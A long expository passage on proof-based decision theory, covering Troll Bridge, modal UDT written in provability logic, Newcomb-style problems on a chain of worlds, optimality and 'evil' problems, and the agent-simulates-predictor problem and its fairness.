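One commenter thought the reasoning was perfectly sane when put into words: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent and the bridge will blow up. The post's author answered with a chess example. Suppose you see a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting your queen in danger. You decide against it because only poor players endanger their queens, and a poor player would bungle the rest. The move looks bad only because you assume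 that making it would turn you into a bad player.

The commenter replied that a weak player who isn't sure of the checkmate may be right to distrust such moves. After a long exchange, the author conceded that it can make sense to expect further mistakes after a move that already looks foolish. The author still objected to circular cases, where the move looks foolish only because one expects to play badly after making it, but was willing to accept that the proof-based agent's reasoning might not be circular in this way.

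Someone else argued that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But this doesn't mean the agent should use the same inference to decide whether to cross. This distinction explains much of the disagreement. A defender of the agent answered that if its code implies it won't do something and it does so anyway, then PA really is inconsistent, and that anyone who wants the agent to reason differently should give it a different theory of logic.

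The objection is stronger against an agent that can weigh risks. *Troll Bridge* describes a probabilistic agent that gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes. If it gives crossing probability zero, it crosses, and if it gives staying probability zero, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability zero.

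Suppose the agent crosses even though its logic proves that crossing yields −10. It was certain that crossing was worse than staying, so only its version of the chicken rule can have made it cross. The troll therefore blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves that crossing yields −10, so the agent stays.

Without this proof, an agent that thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 and would cross. The Löbian agent stays however small it thinks the risk is, and would stay even if the explosion's utility were −0.000001 instead of −10. This looks like a plain mistake, and we can no longer defend it by saying that the agent can't prove the bridge safe, because this agent doesn't need proof to act.

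The agent in this example knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The post claims that more limited agents will behave the same way once they find the Löbian proof. It says that a learner based on logical induction, which gradually assigns probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop. In this version, the troll also blows up the bridge if the agent crosses at random to explore. The post omits the proof for this case, and readers have disputed the claim. A search that can find only finitely many proofs doesn't meet the usual conditions of Löb's theorem, although versions of the theorem exist for proofs of bounded length. An agent that learned by trial and error, without any logic, could get across if its initial estimate of the payoff from crossing were high enough.

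The post doesn't conclude that agents should give up the chicken rule, since that would bring back ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. Replacing the rule would require another way to exclude those proofs, perhaps a complete account of what it means to suppose that a program returns something it doesn't. The post also allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that any agent that reasons logically about itself may be open to arguments of this kind.

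## The same agent written in provability logic

The action of Slepnev's oracle agent depends only on whether S proves certain statements, so in 2014 he and Benja Fallenstein described both the agent and the world with formulas of provability logic instead of programs. These formulas let one calculate what such an agent does, sometimes by hand.

### From programs to formulas

Provability logic has letters that stand for statements, the usual "and", "or", "not" and "implies", the symbol ⊥ for a contradiction, and the symbol □, which here means "PA proves". So □⊥ means "PA is inconsistent". Logicians have studied provability logic since the early 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The standard version is Gödel-Löb logic, or GL, in which Löb's theorem holds. According to *A primer on provability logic*, the main attraction of GL is that it proves a formula exactly when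 PA proves every arithmetical statement of that form. This makes it possible to reason about what PA proves without handling the number codes of proofs.

*From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to translate a pair of programs. The world in its example pays 10 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 if it takes action 2. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10", and otherwise takes action 2. Let A stand for "the agent takes action 1" and U for "the world pays 10". With ↔ for "exactly when", the two programs become:

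- A ↔ □(A implies U)
- U ↔ A

Both letters on the right of the first line are inside the □ because the agent can't run the world and has to prove things about it. The world can run the agent, so A stands outside any □ in the second line.

The two definitions refer to each other, and a circular definition can have no solution, like "p ↔ not p", or many, like "p ↔ p", which every statement satisfies. When every p on the right-hand side is inside a □, the fixed-point theorem of provability logic guarantees that some formula without p satisfies the definition and that any two such formulas are provably equivalent. For example, "p ↔ not □p" defines Gödel's sentence "PA does not prove this sentence", and its solution is "not □⊥", which means that PA is consistent.

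The theorem also covers several formulas that refer to one another, so an agent and a world of this kind always have exactly one joint solution. In the example, replacing U with A gives "A ↔ □(A implies A)". PA proves "A implies A", so A is true, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

Slepnev introduced the approach as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. (The post bears a 2017 date, but readers were already replying to it in 2014.) He keeps the agent's formula, A ↔ □(A implies O), and varies the outcome O:

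| O is | Solution for A | Is A true? | Is O true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| always true | true | yes | yes |
| always false | □⊥ | no | no |
| the same as A | true | yes | yes |
| the opposite of A | □⊥ | no | yes |

O is true in every row where it can be true. Slepnev calls the relation between A and O "logical causality", since both are fixed statements about whole numbers and neither causes the other in the ordinary sense. Demski thought the name wrongly suggested that the method could answer questions such as "what if π were 3?", when it deals only with suppositions about the agent's own action.

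### Searching from the best outcome down

With more actions and outcomes, the agent searches from the best outcome down, as in the version of proof search that Soares and Fallenstein describe. This procedure is known as modal UDT:

```
A():
    for each outcome u, from best to worst:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u":
                return a
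    return the default action
```

Slepnev's own version is equivalent. It first collects all the provable implications, then takes the action in the one with the best outcome. There are finitely many implications to check, so we can write the condition for each action as a formula in which all references to A and U are inside a □.

The procedure has no chicken rule. In the comments, cousin_it said he no longer remembered why the oracle agent had needed one. Fallenstein pointed out that the oracle agent looks for only one utility per action, so it could stop at a spurious utility.

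Modal UDT's search order gives it the same protection, for the reason Soares and Fallenstein gave. A spurious proof that the $10 bill yields nothing can't lead this agent to take the $5, because any proof that the agent leaves the $10 also gives a proof that taking the $10 yields the best outcome, and the agent considers that proof first. If PA is sound, the agent would then receive that outcome.

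Slepnev originally wrote that PA could not prove spurious implications about this agent. Fallenstein gave the five-and-ten problem as a counterexample. If the agent first checks whether taking the 10 yields 10, PA proves that it does and can verify that this ends the search, so PA proves that the agent takes the 10. PA therefore also proves "taking the 5 yields 10". This implication is spurious but harmless, since the agent already has the best outcome. Slepnev agreed, and his post now claims only that spurious implications never lead to a worse outcome.

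### Newcomb's problem on a chain of worlds

One can calculate the agent's action with an infinite chain of worlds, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every formula is either true or false at each world. "And", "or", "not" and "implies" work as usual within a world, and □P holds at a world if P holds at every lower-numbered world. PA proves a formula about the agent and the world exactly when the formula holds at every world in the chain.

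World 0 has no worlds below it, so every □P holds there, including □⊥. It represents the case in which PA is inconsistent. World 1 represents the case in which PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, world 2 the case in which PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on. All these cases are false, but PA can't disprove any of them.

□P can change only once up the chain, from true to false, because a world where P fails remains below all later worlds. The agent asks finitely many questions, so its action eventually stops changing. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* applies this fact to agents that play games. The action the agent settles on is its actual choice, since by then each answer matches what PA proves.

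In Newcomb's problem the outcomes, from best to worst, are 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000 and 0. Suppose the agent checks one-boxing first. The predictor runs the agent, so at every world one-boxing pays 1,000,000 and two-boxing pays 1,000.

1. **World 0.** The agent first asks whether PA proves that one-boxing yields 1,001,000. Every □P holds here, so the answer is yes. The agent one-boxes and gets 1,000,000.
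2. **World 1.** Only world 0 lies below. The agent one-boxed there and got 1,000,000, so "one-boxing yields 1,001,000" fails. The next question is whether two-boxing yields 1,001,000. This holds vacuously at world 0, where the agent did not two-box. The agent two-boxes and gets 1,000.
3. **World 2.** "One-boxing yields 1,001,000" fails at world 0, and "two-boxing yields 1,001,000" fails at world 1. The agent moves on to the next outcome and asks whether one-boxing yields 1,000,000. This is true at world 0 and vacuously true at world 1. The agent one-boxes and gets 1,000,000.
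4. **World 3 and above.** The first two statements still fail, and "one-boxing yields 1,000,000" holds at every lower world. The agent one-boxes.

So the agent's actual choice is to one-box. At worlds 0 and 1 it acts on a "proof" of an outcome it can't get, much as it would under the chicken rule. If it checked two-boxing first, its actions at these two worlds would be reversed, but it would still one-box from world 2 on.

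The chain also shows how strong a system must be to predict the agent. PA can't prove that the agent one-boxes, because the agent two-boxes at world 1. PA+1 rules out only world 0, so it can't prove this either. PA+2 rules out worlds 0 and 1 and does prove it.

Fallenstein used modal UDT to show that an implicit chicken rule has the same drawback as an explicit one. In a variant of the five-and-ten problem, a safe action always yields the middle of three outcomes. A risky action yields the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it yields the worst. An agent that always takes the risky action gets the best outcome. If modal UDT checks the risky action first, it takes that action only at world 0, where PA "proves" everything and the outcome is the worst. From world 1 on, it takes the safe action. PA therefore proves that the risky action yields the worst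 outcome, and the agent gets the middle one. As in Troll Bridge, the agent judges an action by cases in which it would take that action only because its logic was inconsistent.

### A program that does the calculation

A computer can decide whether GL proves any given formula. This problem is PSPACE-complete, which suggests that some long formulas would take too much time to decide, but the formulas for simple agents are short. Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff had already written a program that works out how such agents play against each other. In February 2015, Fallenstein and Soares extended it to modal UDT.

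Fallenstein and his colleagues tried a version of Newcomb's problem in which Omega, instead of running the agent, fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. According to the program, modal UDT takes its default action, whatever that is. They thought they had proved a different result on a whiteboard, but when they rechecked the proof, they found a mistake.

The chain shows how the program's answer comes about if the agent checks one-boxing first:

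| World | Opaque box | Statement the agent acts on | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full | one-boxing yields 1,001,000 | one-box | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | full | two-boxing yields 1,001,000 | two-box | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | empty | two-boxing yields 1,001,000 | two-box | 1,000 |
| 3 | empty | one-boxing yields 1,000,000 | one-box | 0 |
| 4 and above | empty | none | default | 1,000 or 0 |

By world 4, each action has led to at least two different payoffs, so PA proves no single payoff for either. The agent two-boxes at worlds 1 and 2, so PA cannot prove that it one-boxes, and the box is therefore empty. Even an agent whose default is to one-box gets nothing, but a program that always one-boxes gets the million.

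If the agent checks two-boxing first, the same method gives an even odder result, in which the agent one-boxes and gets nothing. The only payoff PA proves for either action is 0 for one-boxing, and modal UDT takes any action with a proven outcome before it falls back on its default.

### When modal UDT gets the best outcome

Fallenstein proved in November 2014 that modal UDT can do as well as possible on a large class of "provably extensional" problems. A problem is provably extensional if GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, which is a formal version of fairness. This holds whenever the world only runs the agent, so that the agent's action never appears inside a □. Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor qualifies for this reason, but the version in which Omega searches for proofs does not.

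For every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom that one can add to PA so that modal UDT, searching for proofs in the stronger system, gets the best outcome available to any agent. The proof has three main steps:

1. Each action has a definite outcome in such a problem. Take as the new axiom a list of these outcomes.
2. Let a be the first action, in the agent's search order, that leads to the best achievable outcome. The stronger system proves that taking a yields this outcome, so the search stops there at the latest.
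3. Suppose that the search stopped earlier. The agent would then take an action that the system had proved to yield a better outcome, or an action before a that it had proved to yield the same outcome. Since the system is sound, the proof would be correct. But no action yields a better outcome, and none before a yields the same one.

The axiom nearly gives the agent the answer, which makes the theorem look weaker than it is. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a version that a reader had suggested. In this version, modal UDT does at least as well as any other decision theory expressible in this framework, provided that modal UDT's proof system proves which action the other theory takes and what outcome it gets. The search eventually reaches that action and outcome, and it stops earlier only if it finds something at least as good.

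A comment on the post credits Fallenstein and Herreshoff with removing the need for special axioms. Every formula without letters settles into its true value at some point on the chain, and PA+n rules out the worlds below n. PA+n therefore proves everything the agent needs to know about the problem if n is large enough. According to the comment, the optimality result also holds for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

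Modal UDT can choose a losing action when n is too small. Suppose action 1 wins if PA is consistent and action 2 wins if it is not. Modal UDT searches for proofs in PA and checks action 1 first. On the chain, it takes action 1 at world 0 and loses, takes action 2 at world 1 and loses, and takes action 1 at world 2 and wins. From world 3 on, the only implication that holds at all lower worlds is that action 2 loses, so the agent takes action 2 and loses, although action 1 would win. If it searches in PA+1 instead, it proves that action 1 wins and takes it.

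Modal UDT can therefore take a bad action because it has correctly proved that the action is bad and has no proof about the better one. The theorem guarantees that a stronger system would prevent this, but the agent can't use it to tell how strong a system its problem requires.

### "Evil" problems

No fixed strength is enough for every problem. A LessWrong contributor, drnickbone, had argued that every decision theory does worse than some simple rival on some fair problem. Fallenstein formalized this argument in provability logic in November 2014, the day before posting the optimality result.

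In the "evil" problem for a decision theory T, an agent gets the second-best outcome if it does what T would do in that same problem, and the best outcome if it does anything else. The fixed-point theorem ensures that this self-referential problem is well defined. The problem is also provably extensional, because T's action is fixed and so the outcome depends only on the agent's own action. T therefore always gets the second-best outcome, even though an agent that always takes some other action would get the best.

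Suppose there are two actions and T is modal UDT with PA. T takes action 1 at world 0 and action 2 at world 1, and gets the second-best outcome both times. From world 2 on, T takes action 1, because it can act on the implication that action 1 yields the second-best outcome. An agent that always takes action 2 therefore wins. Modal UDT with PA+2 also wins, because it can prove that T takes action 1, but it fails on the problem that is evil for modal UDT with PA+2.

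This is compatible with the optimality result, which lets us choose the formal system after seeing the problem. An evil problem requires the decision theory, including its formal system, to be fixed beforehand.

Fallenstein was not much troubled by evil problems because they compare T with a different agent. If T itself had returned the other action, the world's prediction would have been different too, and T would still have received the second-best outcome. This is a reasonable defence of T's choice. However, the optimality result also compares modal UDT with other agents, so one can't cite that result as an achievement while dismissing evil problems for making the same kind of comparison.

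### Worlds that search for proofs about the agent

The optimality result does not apply when the world's payoff depends on what some system proves about the agent. Patrick LaVictoire found two simple worlds of this kind. The first gives the good outcome exactly when PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and the second exactly when PA proves that the agent takes action 2. Always taking action 1 wins in the first world and always taking action 2 wins in the second, but no single decision theory written in this framework wins in both.

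At world 0 of the chain, every □P holds, so the agent gets the answer "yes" to every question it can ask and takes the same action whichever problem it faces. PA proves that the agent takes an action only if the agent takes it at every world in the chain, including world 0. PA therefore can't prove that the agent takes action 1 in one problem and action 2 in the other.

LaVictoire conjectured that a predictor stronger than the agent would avoid such trouble if the agent used an "escalating" version of modal UDT. This version uses PA+1 for its first proof search, PA+2 for its second, and so on. Each search can then assume that the earlier systems are consistent, and so prove that the earlier searches failed. The predictor uses PA+m, where m is larger than the number of searches. The payoff is a simple function of the agent's action and of which actions PA+m proves that the agent takes. Specifically,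 LaVictoire conjectured that the predictor would always prove which action the agent takes, and that the agent would choose the best action given a correct prediction.

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes both parts. The first counterexample is this world:

```
U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if PA+100 proves "A()=2" else 0
    else:
        return 5
```

The agent makes up to four searches:

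1. It looks for a proof in PA+1 that action 1 yields 10. If it found one, it would take action 1 and receive 10. PA+100 would then have proved that it takes action 2, which would be false. Since PA+100 is sound, the search fails.
2. It looks for a proof that action 2 yields 10, but the code pays 5 for action 2.
3. It looks for a proof that action 1 yields 5, but the code never pays 5 for action 1.
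4. It looks for a proof that action 2 yields 5, finds one and takes action 2.

PA+100 can't prove that the agent takes action 2, because it rules out only the worlds below 100, and at world 100 the agent still takes action 1. With all the lower worlds ruled out, PA+100 "proves" everything at world 100, including that the agent takes action 2. The same is true at all the worlds below, so action 1 yields 10 at each of them and the agent's first search succeeds.

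The second counterexample swaps the 10 and the 0:

```
U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 0 if PA+100 proves "A()=2" else 10
    else:
        return 5
```

To prove that action 1 yields 10, the agent would have to rule out that PA+100 proves "A()=2" while the agent takes action 1. PA+1 can't do this, because it can't prove that PA+100 is consistent. The next two searches fail as before, and the fourth again leads the agent to take action 2 and get 5. This time the predictor is right, since PA+100 does prove that the agent takes action 2. But modal UDT still does worse than an agent that always takes action 1, which would get 10 because PA+100 would not prove that it takes action 2.

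Replacing 100 with a larger number would only make the same problem appear at a higher level. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests giving the predictor PA+Π1 instead, which is PA together with every true statement that some particular search never succeeds. This is enough, as *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* explains, because the agent's action depends only on which of its proof searches succeed. PA can confirm each success by checking the proof, and the added axioms cover each failure, so the predictor can prove what the agent does. To find such a proof, the predictor needs a second-level oracle, which can answer questions about programs that use an ordinary halting oracle.

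## When the agent can work out the prediction before it decides

In most of the problems so far, the predictor could run the agent's code or search a proof system at least as strong as the agent's. The computer scientist Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has the advantage: it follows UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full. The predictor can't simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and resources. Slepnev published the problem in 2011 as "agent simulates predictor" (ASP), in *Example decision theory problem*.

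### Why the stronger agent gets less

Before it decides, the agent simulates the predictor and learns the prediction. From this it derives what is in the opaque box, and those contents stay the same whichever action it considers. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent takes both.

The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything. It knows that the agent will work out the prediction and then take both boxes, so it predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows this, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

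A program whose entire code is "return 1" would get $1,000,000, because even a weak predictor can tell what it will do. The agent gets $999,000 less than that because it can simulate the predictor.

The predictor makes no mistake in this story, since it predicts two-boxing and the agent two-boxes. The prediction fails to match the action only in the case the agent imagines, where it one-boxes and finds the box empty. One reader thought the story contradicted itself, because it assumes that the predictor foresees the agent's choice, but the agent holds the prediction fixed when it weighs its options. The reader withdrew the objection when asked which prediction was wrong.

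### LaVictoire's lemma

In his 2015 model, Patrick LaVictoire separates two kinds of strength to explain how a weaker program can be right about a stronger one. A program may be able to search through more proofs, or it may have stronger axioms that let it prove more with a short proof. One program in the model searches all the proofs in PA. The other searches only proofs of up to N symbols, but it uses ZFC, which proves that PA is sound. The outcome depends on which program is the agent.

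The world program U is the earlier variant of Newcomb's problem in which a separate program makes the prediction. That program, previously called B, is now called Omega.

Omega looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes, and stops at the first it finds. If it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, it returns 1 and fills the box. If it finds a proof that the agent two-boxes, or finds neither proof, it returns 2 and leaves the box empty. Informal statements of the problem tend to omit the case where Omega finds neither proof.

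The agent works like modal UDT. It goes through the payoffs 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000 and 0 in that order, looking for a proof that some action leads to each payoff. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof, and two-boxes if it finds none.

Both cases rest on a lemma about any program X that returns 1 or 2 and that ZFC can quickly prove will halt within a stated number of steps:

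ZFC has a short proof of "X()=1 exactly when PA proves X()=1".

The proof has two directions.

1. Suppose that PA proves X()=1. ZFC proves that everything PA proves is true, so it can conclude that X()=1.
2. Suppose that X()=1. X halts, so PA can prove its output by retracing the run. ZFC can prove that such a trace exists without writing it out.

The same argument works for the output 2. A "short" proof is roughly as long as the step limit written in digits, plus a fixed amount of argument. A limit of a billion, for example, has only ten digits. If N is large enough, the proof fits easily into a search of up to N symbols.

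LaVictoire first said that the length of the trace in PA was proportional to the number of steps, but a commenter pointed out that this is too low. Each line of the obvious trace has to describe the program's memory, which may grow as the program runs. The lemma still holds because it only requires that the trace exist.

### When the agent trusts the predictor

Suppose the agent searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols and Omega searches all proofs in PA. LaVictoire calls this case "agent trusts predictor". If N is large enough, the agent one-boxes and finds the box full.

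1. The agent's search is finite, so the lemma applies to A. ZFC has a short proof that A returns 1 exactly when PA proves that it does. It also proves that PA never proves the wrong action, so Omega fills the box exactly when the agent one-boxes.
2. From this and the code of U, ZFC has short proofs of "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000".
3. Before it reaches the first of these, the agent might look for proofs that either action yields 1,001,000, or that two-boxing yields 1,000,000. Suppose it found one. It would take that action, and ZFC could prove this by tracing the run. ZFC would then have proved two different payoffs for an action it had also proved the agent takes, so it would be inconsistent.
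4. If ZFC is consistent, those searches fail. The agent finds the proof that one-boxing yields 1,000,000, and returns 1.
5. Since A has halted with the output 1, PA has a proof of "A()=1". Omega has no length limit, so it finds the proof and fills the box.

The agent gets $1,000,000. Omega may need an astronomically long proof to find out what the agent does, but the agent needs only a short proof that Omega's prediction will be correct.

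### When the agent simulates the predictor

Swapping the searches gives the problem called "agent simulates predictor". Omega searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols, and the agent searches all the proofs in PA. This setup closely resembles the formal version in Slepnev's 2011 post. If N is large enough, the agent two-boxes and the box is empty.

1. Omega's search is the finite one this time, so the lemma applies to Omega. ZFC has a short proof that whatever Omega returns, PA proves that it returns it.
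2. Suppose Omega()=1. PA proves this, and with the code of U it also proves "A()=2 implies U()=1,001,000". The agent looks for that payoff first. It can't instead find a proof that one-boxing yields 1,001,000, because it would then one-box and get only 1,000,000, and PA would have proved something false. So the agent two-boxes.
3. Suppose Omega()=2. PA proves this too, and therefore proves "A()=2 implies U()=1,000". Could the agent find anything else first? It would have to be a proof that some action yields more than 1,000, or that one-boxing yields 1,000. The agent would act on it and get less than the proof promised, so PA would again have proved something false. The agent therefore reaches the proof about two-boxing and two-boxes.
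4. The agent two-boxes either way. This argument used only the code of the programs and the soundness of PA, so ZFC can carry it out in a short proof.
5. Omega finds a proof that the agent two-boxes, returns 2 and leaves the box empty. (It can't have stopped earlier at a proof that the agent one-boxes, unless ZFC is inconsistent.)

The agent gets $1,000. Omega could not have run the agent's search and did not need to. It reasoned about what an agent of this kind does once the agent knows the prediction, and found that the agent does the same thing whichever prediction Omega makes.

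### What each side knows about the other

| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's search | ZFC, up to N symbols | all of PA |
| Omega's search | all of PA | ZFC, up to N symbols |
| Can the agent prove what Omega predicts? | no | yes |
| Can the agent prove that Omega is right? | yes | no |
| Agent's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

When the agent trusts the predictor, it can't calculate the prediction. To do so, it would have to follow Omega's search until Omega found a proof about A, and the agent would then learn its own action. The length limit rules this out, as it did for Slepnev's 2010 agent. But the agent does have a proof that the prediction matches its action, which is enough to show that one-boxing pays a million.

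An agent that simulates the predictor learns the prediction but has no proof that the prediction is right. If PA is sound, it can't prove both that Omega predicts two-boxing and that Omega's prediction always matches the agent's action. Suppose it did. PA would then prove that the agent does not one-box, and so, vacuously, that if the agent one-boxes, it gets $1,001,000. The agent would find this proof while looking for the highest payoff and would one-box, so PA would have proved something false.

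Modal UDT has a built-in form of the chicken rule, so an agent that can prove what the prediction is can't also prove that the prediction is correct. If it could prove both, it could deduce its own action. The protection against spurious proofs thus also prevents the agent from connecting its choice to the contents of the box.

### The same result without a length limit

LaVictoire later wrote up a version of the result that doesn't use the number N, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's. This version replaces the unlimited search in PA with a search in PA+Π1, which again needs a second-level oracle. It also replaces the limited search in ZFC with an unlimited one, for which an ordinary halting oracle is enough.

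The lemma now concerns statements built with "and", "or" and "not" from claims that particular searches never succeed. For any such statement φ, ZFC proves "φ exactly when PA+Π1 proves φ". ZFC proves that PA+Π1 is sound, so φ is true if PA+Π1 proves it. Conversely, if φ is true, PA+Π1 proves it, because the added axioms include every true claim that a search never succeeds, and PA can check the searches that do succeed.

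Statements about modal UDT's action and Omega's prediction are both of this kind, so both arguments still hold. An agent with ZFC and the weaker oracle one-boxes against a predictor with PA+Π1 and the stronger oracle. If they swap axioms and oracles, the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000. The problem arises because one side has stronger axioms and the other has more computing power, and no choice of N would remove it.

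### The timing problem

The agent in ASP observes nothing, so it has one possible input and each of its policies consists of a single action. Choosing a whole mapping from observations to actions, as UDT 1.1 does, is therefore no different from choosing a single action.

In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, Omega fills the large box with a million dollars only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. An agent that updates on what it sees would take both boxes if it saw the million, so it never sees it. An updateless agent chooses its policy without assuming that the box is full, so it one-boxes. In ASP, the agent learns the contents of the box by proof instead of by sight, but it does assume them when it compares its actions.

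The timing problem arises because the agent treats the prediction as an established fact before it has compared its actions. UDT excludes observations from this comparison but includes every logical fact that the search finds. The predictor is a program, so its output is one of those facts.

"Before" here refers to the order in which the agent derives things, not the order of events. Even if Omega filled the box a minute after the agent chose, the agent would still treat the contents as fixed and take both boxes, as long as it could calculate what Omega would do before choosing.

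Everything the agent derives is true, including that Omega returns 2 and that "A()=1 implies U()=0". But its proof leaves out that Omega returns 2 because the agent two-boxes. The agent gets the prediction by running Omega's code to the end, as one would calculate the digits of π, so it finds a constant and misses that the prediction also depends on its own decision. Nesov had hoped that proof search would let an agent discover for itself where its decision matters. In ASP, the agent's extra computing power lets it work out the prediction without discovering this.

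Proposed remedies either restrict the agent's proof search so that a limited predictor can follow it, or have the agent commit to a policy early in its reasoning.

### The number game

ASP seems to have started as a simplified bargaining problem. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. One player is a human and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate the human completely.

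The human doesn't know how UDT works but has heard that the agent is a very powerful predictor. The human writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write whichever number earns it the most. The agent simulates the human and learns that the number is 9. Writing 1 yields $1 and every other number yields nothing, so it writes 1. Writing 10 would have been worse for the human, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, and would have no reason to write the 0 that the human needed to get any money.

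Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev's 2011 post, apparently by mistake. In the answers to Chris Leong's *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, a contributor says they could not find the game in Slepnev's post and claims to have been the first to propose it as a difficulty for UDT. The contributor also believes that Drescher distilled ASP from it, much as Newcomb's problem can serve as a distilled Prisoner's Dilemma.

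One reader doubted that a very capable UDT agent would settle for $1. The reader argued that the agent should realize that an opponent who expected a refusal would have written a lower number, and so it should not be the kind of agent that gives in to a 9. The reply was that everyone wants a decision theory that reasons like this, but a proof-based agent writes 1 by definition. The open question was whether anyone could write an algorithm that does better.

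*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* cuts the game down to two options each. The players may write 1 or 2, and get paid only if the sum is at most 3:

| | Agent writes 1 | Agent writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human writes 1 | human $1, agent $1 | human $1, agent $2 |
| Human writes 2 | human $2, agent $1 | $0 each |

In the small version, the trick can work even if the agent is often wrong. Suppose the agent predicts the human correctly with probability p and gives its best response to that prediction. Writing 1 earns the human $1 for certain. Writing 2 earns $2 if the agent predicts it and nothing otherwise, an average of $2p. The human should therefore write 2 whenever the agent is right more than half the time.

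Commenters pointed out that this isn't really a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is better whatever the other player does. Here a player who knows that the other will write 2 does best by writing 1. The game is closer to Chicken, where a perfect predictor loses to an opponent who resolves not to swerve, because it foresees this and has to swerve. An opponent that can't reason at all, such as a car with its accelerator held down, would also beat the predictor.

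Several of them concluded that there was nothing to explain. The economist Thomas Schelling had shown long before how a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up options. If the agent is sure to foresee the human's 9, the human has in effect made a binding commitment, and would have achieved the same by showing the number and leaving the room.

I accept this as an explanation of why the human does well, but not as a defence of the agent. Nobody in the game moves first. The agent puts itself in the position of the second player by calculating the human's number and then treating it as given. If the human were a program that always wrote 9, answering 1 would be right, since refusing would gain nothing. But the human in the story writes 9 because of what UDT agents do, so a different kind of agent would have faced a different number.

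The agent can't solve the problem by resolving to always write 9, either. If the other player has made the same resolution, both get nothing. The resolution also has to influence the other player's reasoning, and the human in the story knows almost nothing about the agent except that it predicts well.

In ASP, the agent loses the million even though it has no rival, since Omega gains nothing by leaving the box empty. In the number game, by contrast, the human gains what the agent gives up, so one can say that the agent faced a better bargainer.

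### Is the problem fair?

Leong's *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* starts with an extreme case of unfairness, a world that penalises every agent that doesn't choose its options alphabetically. Defenders of functional decision theory say that Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor responds only to which action the agent takes, not to how the agent chooses it. Leong accepts this for Newcomb's problem but doubts it holds for ASP, where the predictor can follow an agent's reasoning only if that reasoning is simple enough.

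By the usual definition Leong is right, because the payoff doesn't depend only on the output. Suppose two programs both one-box. One is "return 1", and the other returns 1 after a long computation whose result Omega can't prove in N symbols. Omega fills the box only for the first, so their payoffs differ by a million dollars even though their outputs are the same.

One of the answers confirms this on technical grounds. Its author had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT: single-player game trees, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. The three are essentially equivalent, and ASP doesn't fit any of them. But none covers ordinary programs without oracles, and the author had not managed to define a fair class that does. Real agents are ordinary programs, so the definitions may exclude ASP because they don't account for limited computing power.

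The contributor who claims credit for the number game disagreed, arguing that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and that ASP captures something about bargaining. Leong answered that real life is often unfair, and that a "fair" class should be one in which a single algorithm can do as well as possible on every problem. The contributor then asked what one gains by excluding ASP from the class, when it doesn't look impossible to solve. Leong replied that studying such classes had been productive, since one had led to causal decision theory and another to timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory.

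Leong also suspected that an agent that did well on ASP would do badly elsewhere. The contributor replied that if one theory handles ASP and another handles everything else, one can build a third that works out which kind of problem it faces and applies the right theory. But working this out is part of the agent's reasoning, so a limited predictor has to be able to follow that part too. If the agent simulates the predictor to classify the problem, it has already worked out the prediction before deciding, which is what causes the trouble in ASP.

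Another answer is that ASP is fair when it is repeated. In a long series of ASP problems, the agent and the predictor both know what happened in all the earlier ones. The predictor uses logical induction, so if the agent keeps to some policy, the predictor will eventually learn it, regardless of the source code behind it. The problem is then fair because only the policy matters. According to this answer, asymptotic decision theory, which evaluates agents over such series, also contains a formal notion of fairness that includes ASP.

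This change makes ASP fair, but it also makes it a different problem, since Drescher's agent meets the predictor only once and has no record to be judged on. The agent would still do badly in the changed problem. If it calculated the prediction afresh in every round and took both boxes, the predictor would learn to expect that, and the agent would earn only $1,000 a round.

The alphabetical world also differs from ASP in that an agent has to give up choosing by consequences to win, unless the best option happens to come first in the alphabet. A commenter on Slepnev's post observed that ASP is milder. It penalises reasoning that the predictor can't follow, so an agent that reasons about consequences in a way the predictor can follow might still win.

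### Is two-boxing right for an agent that lacks trust?

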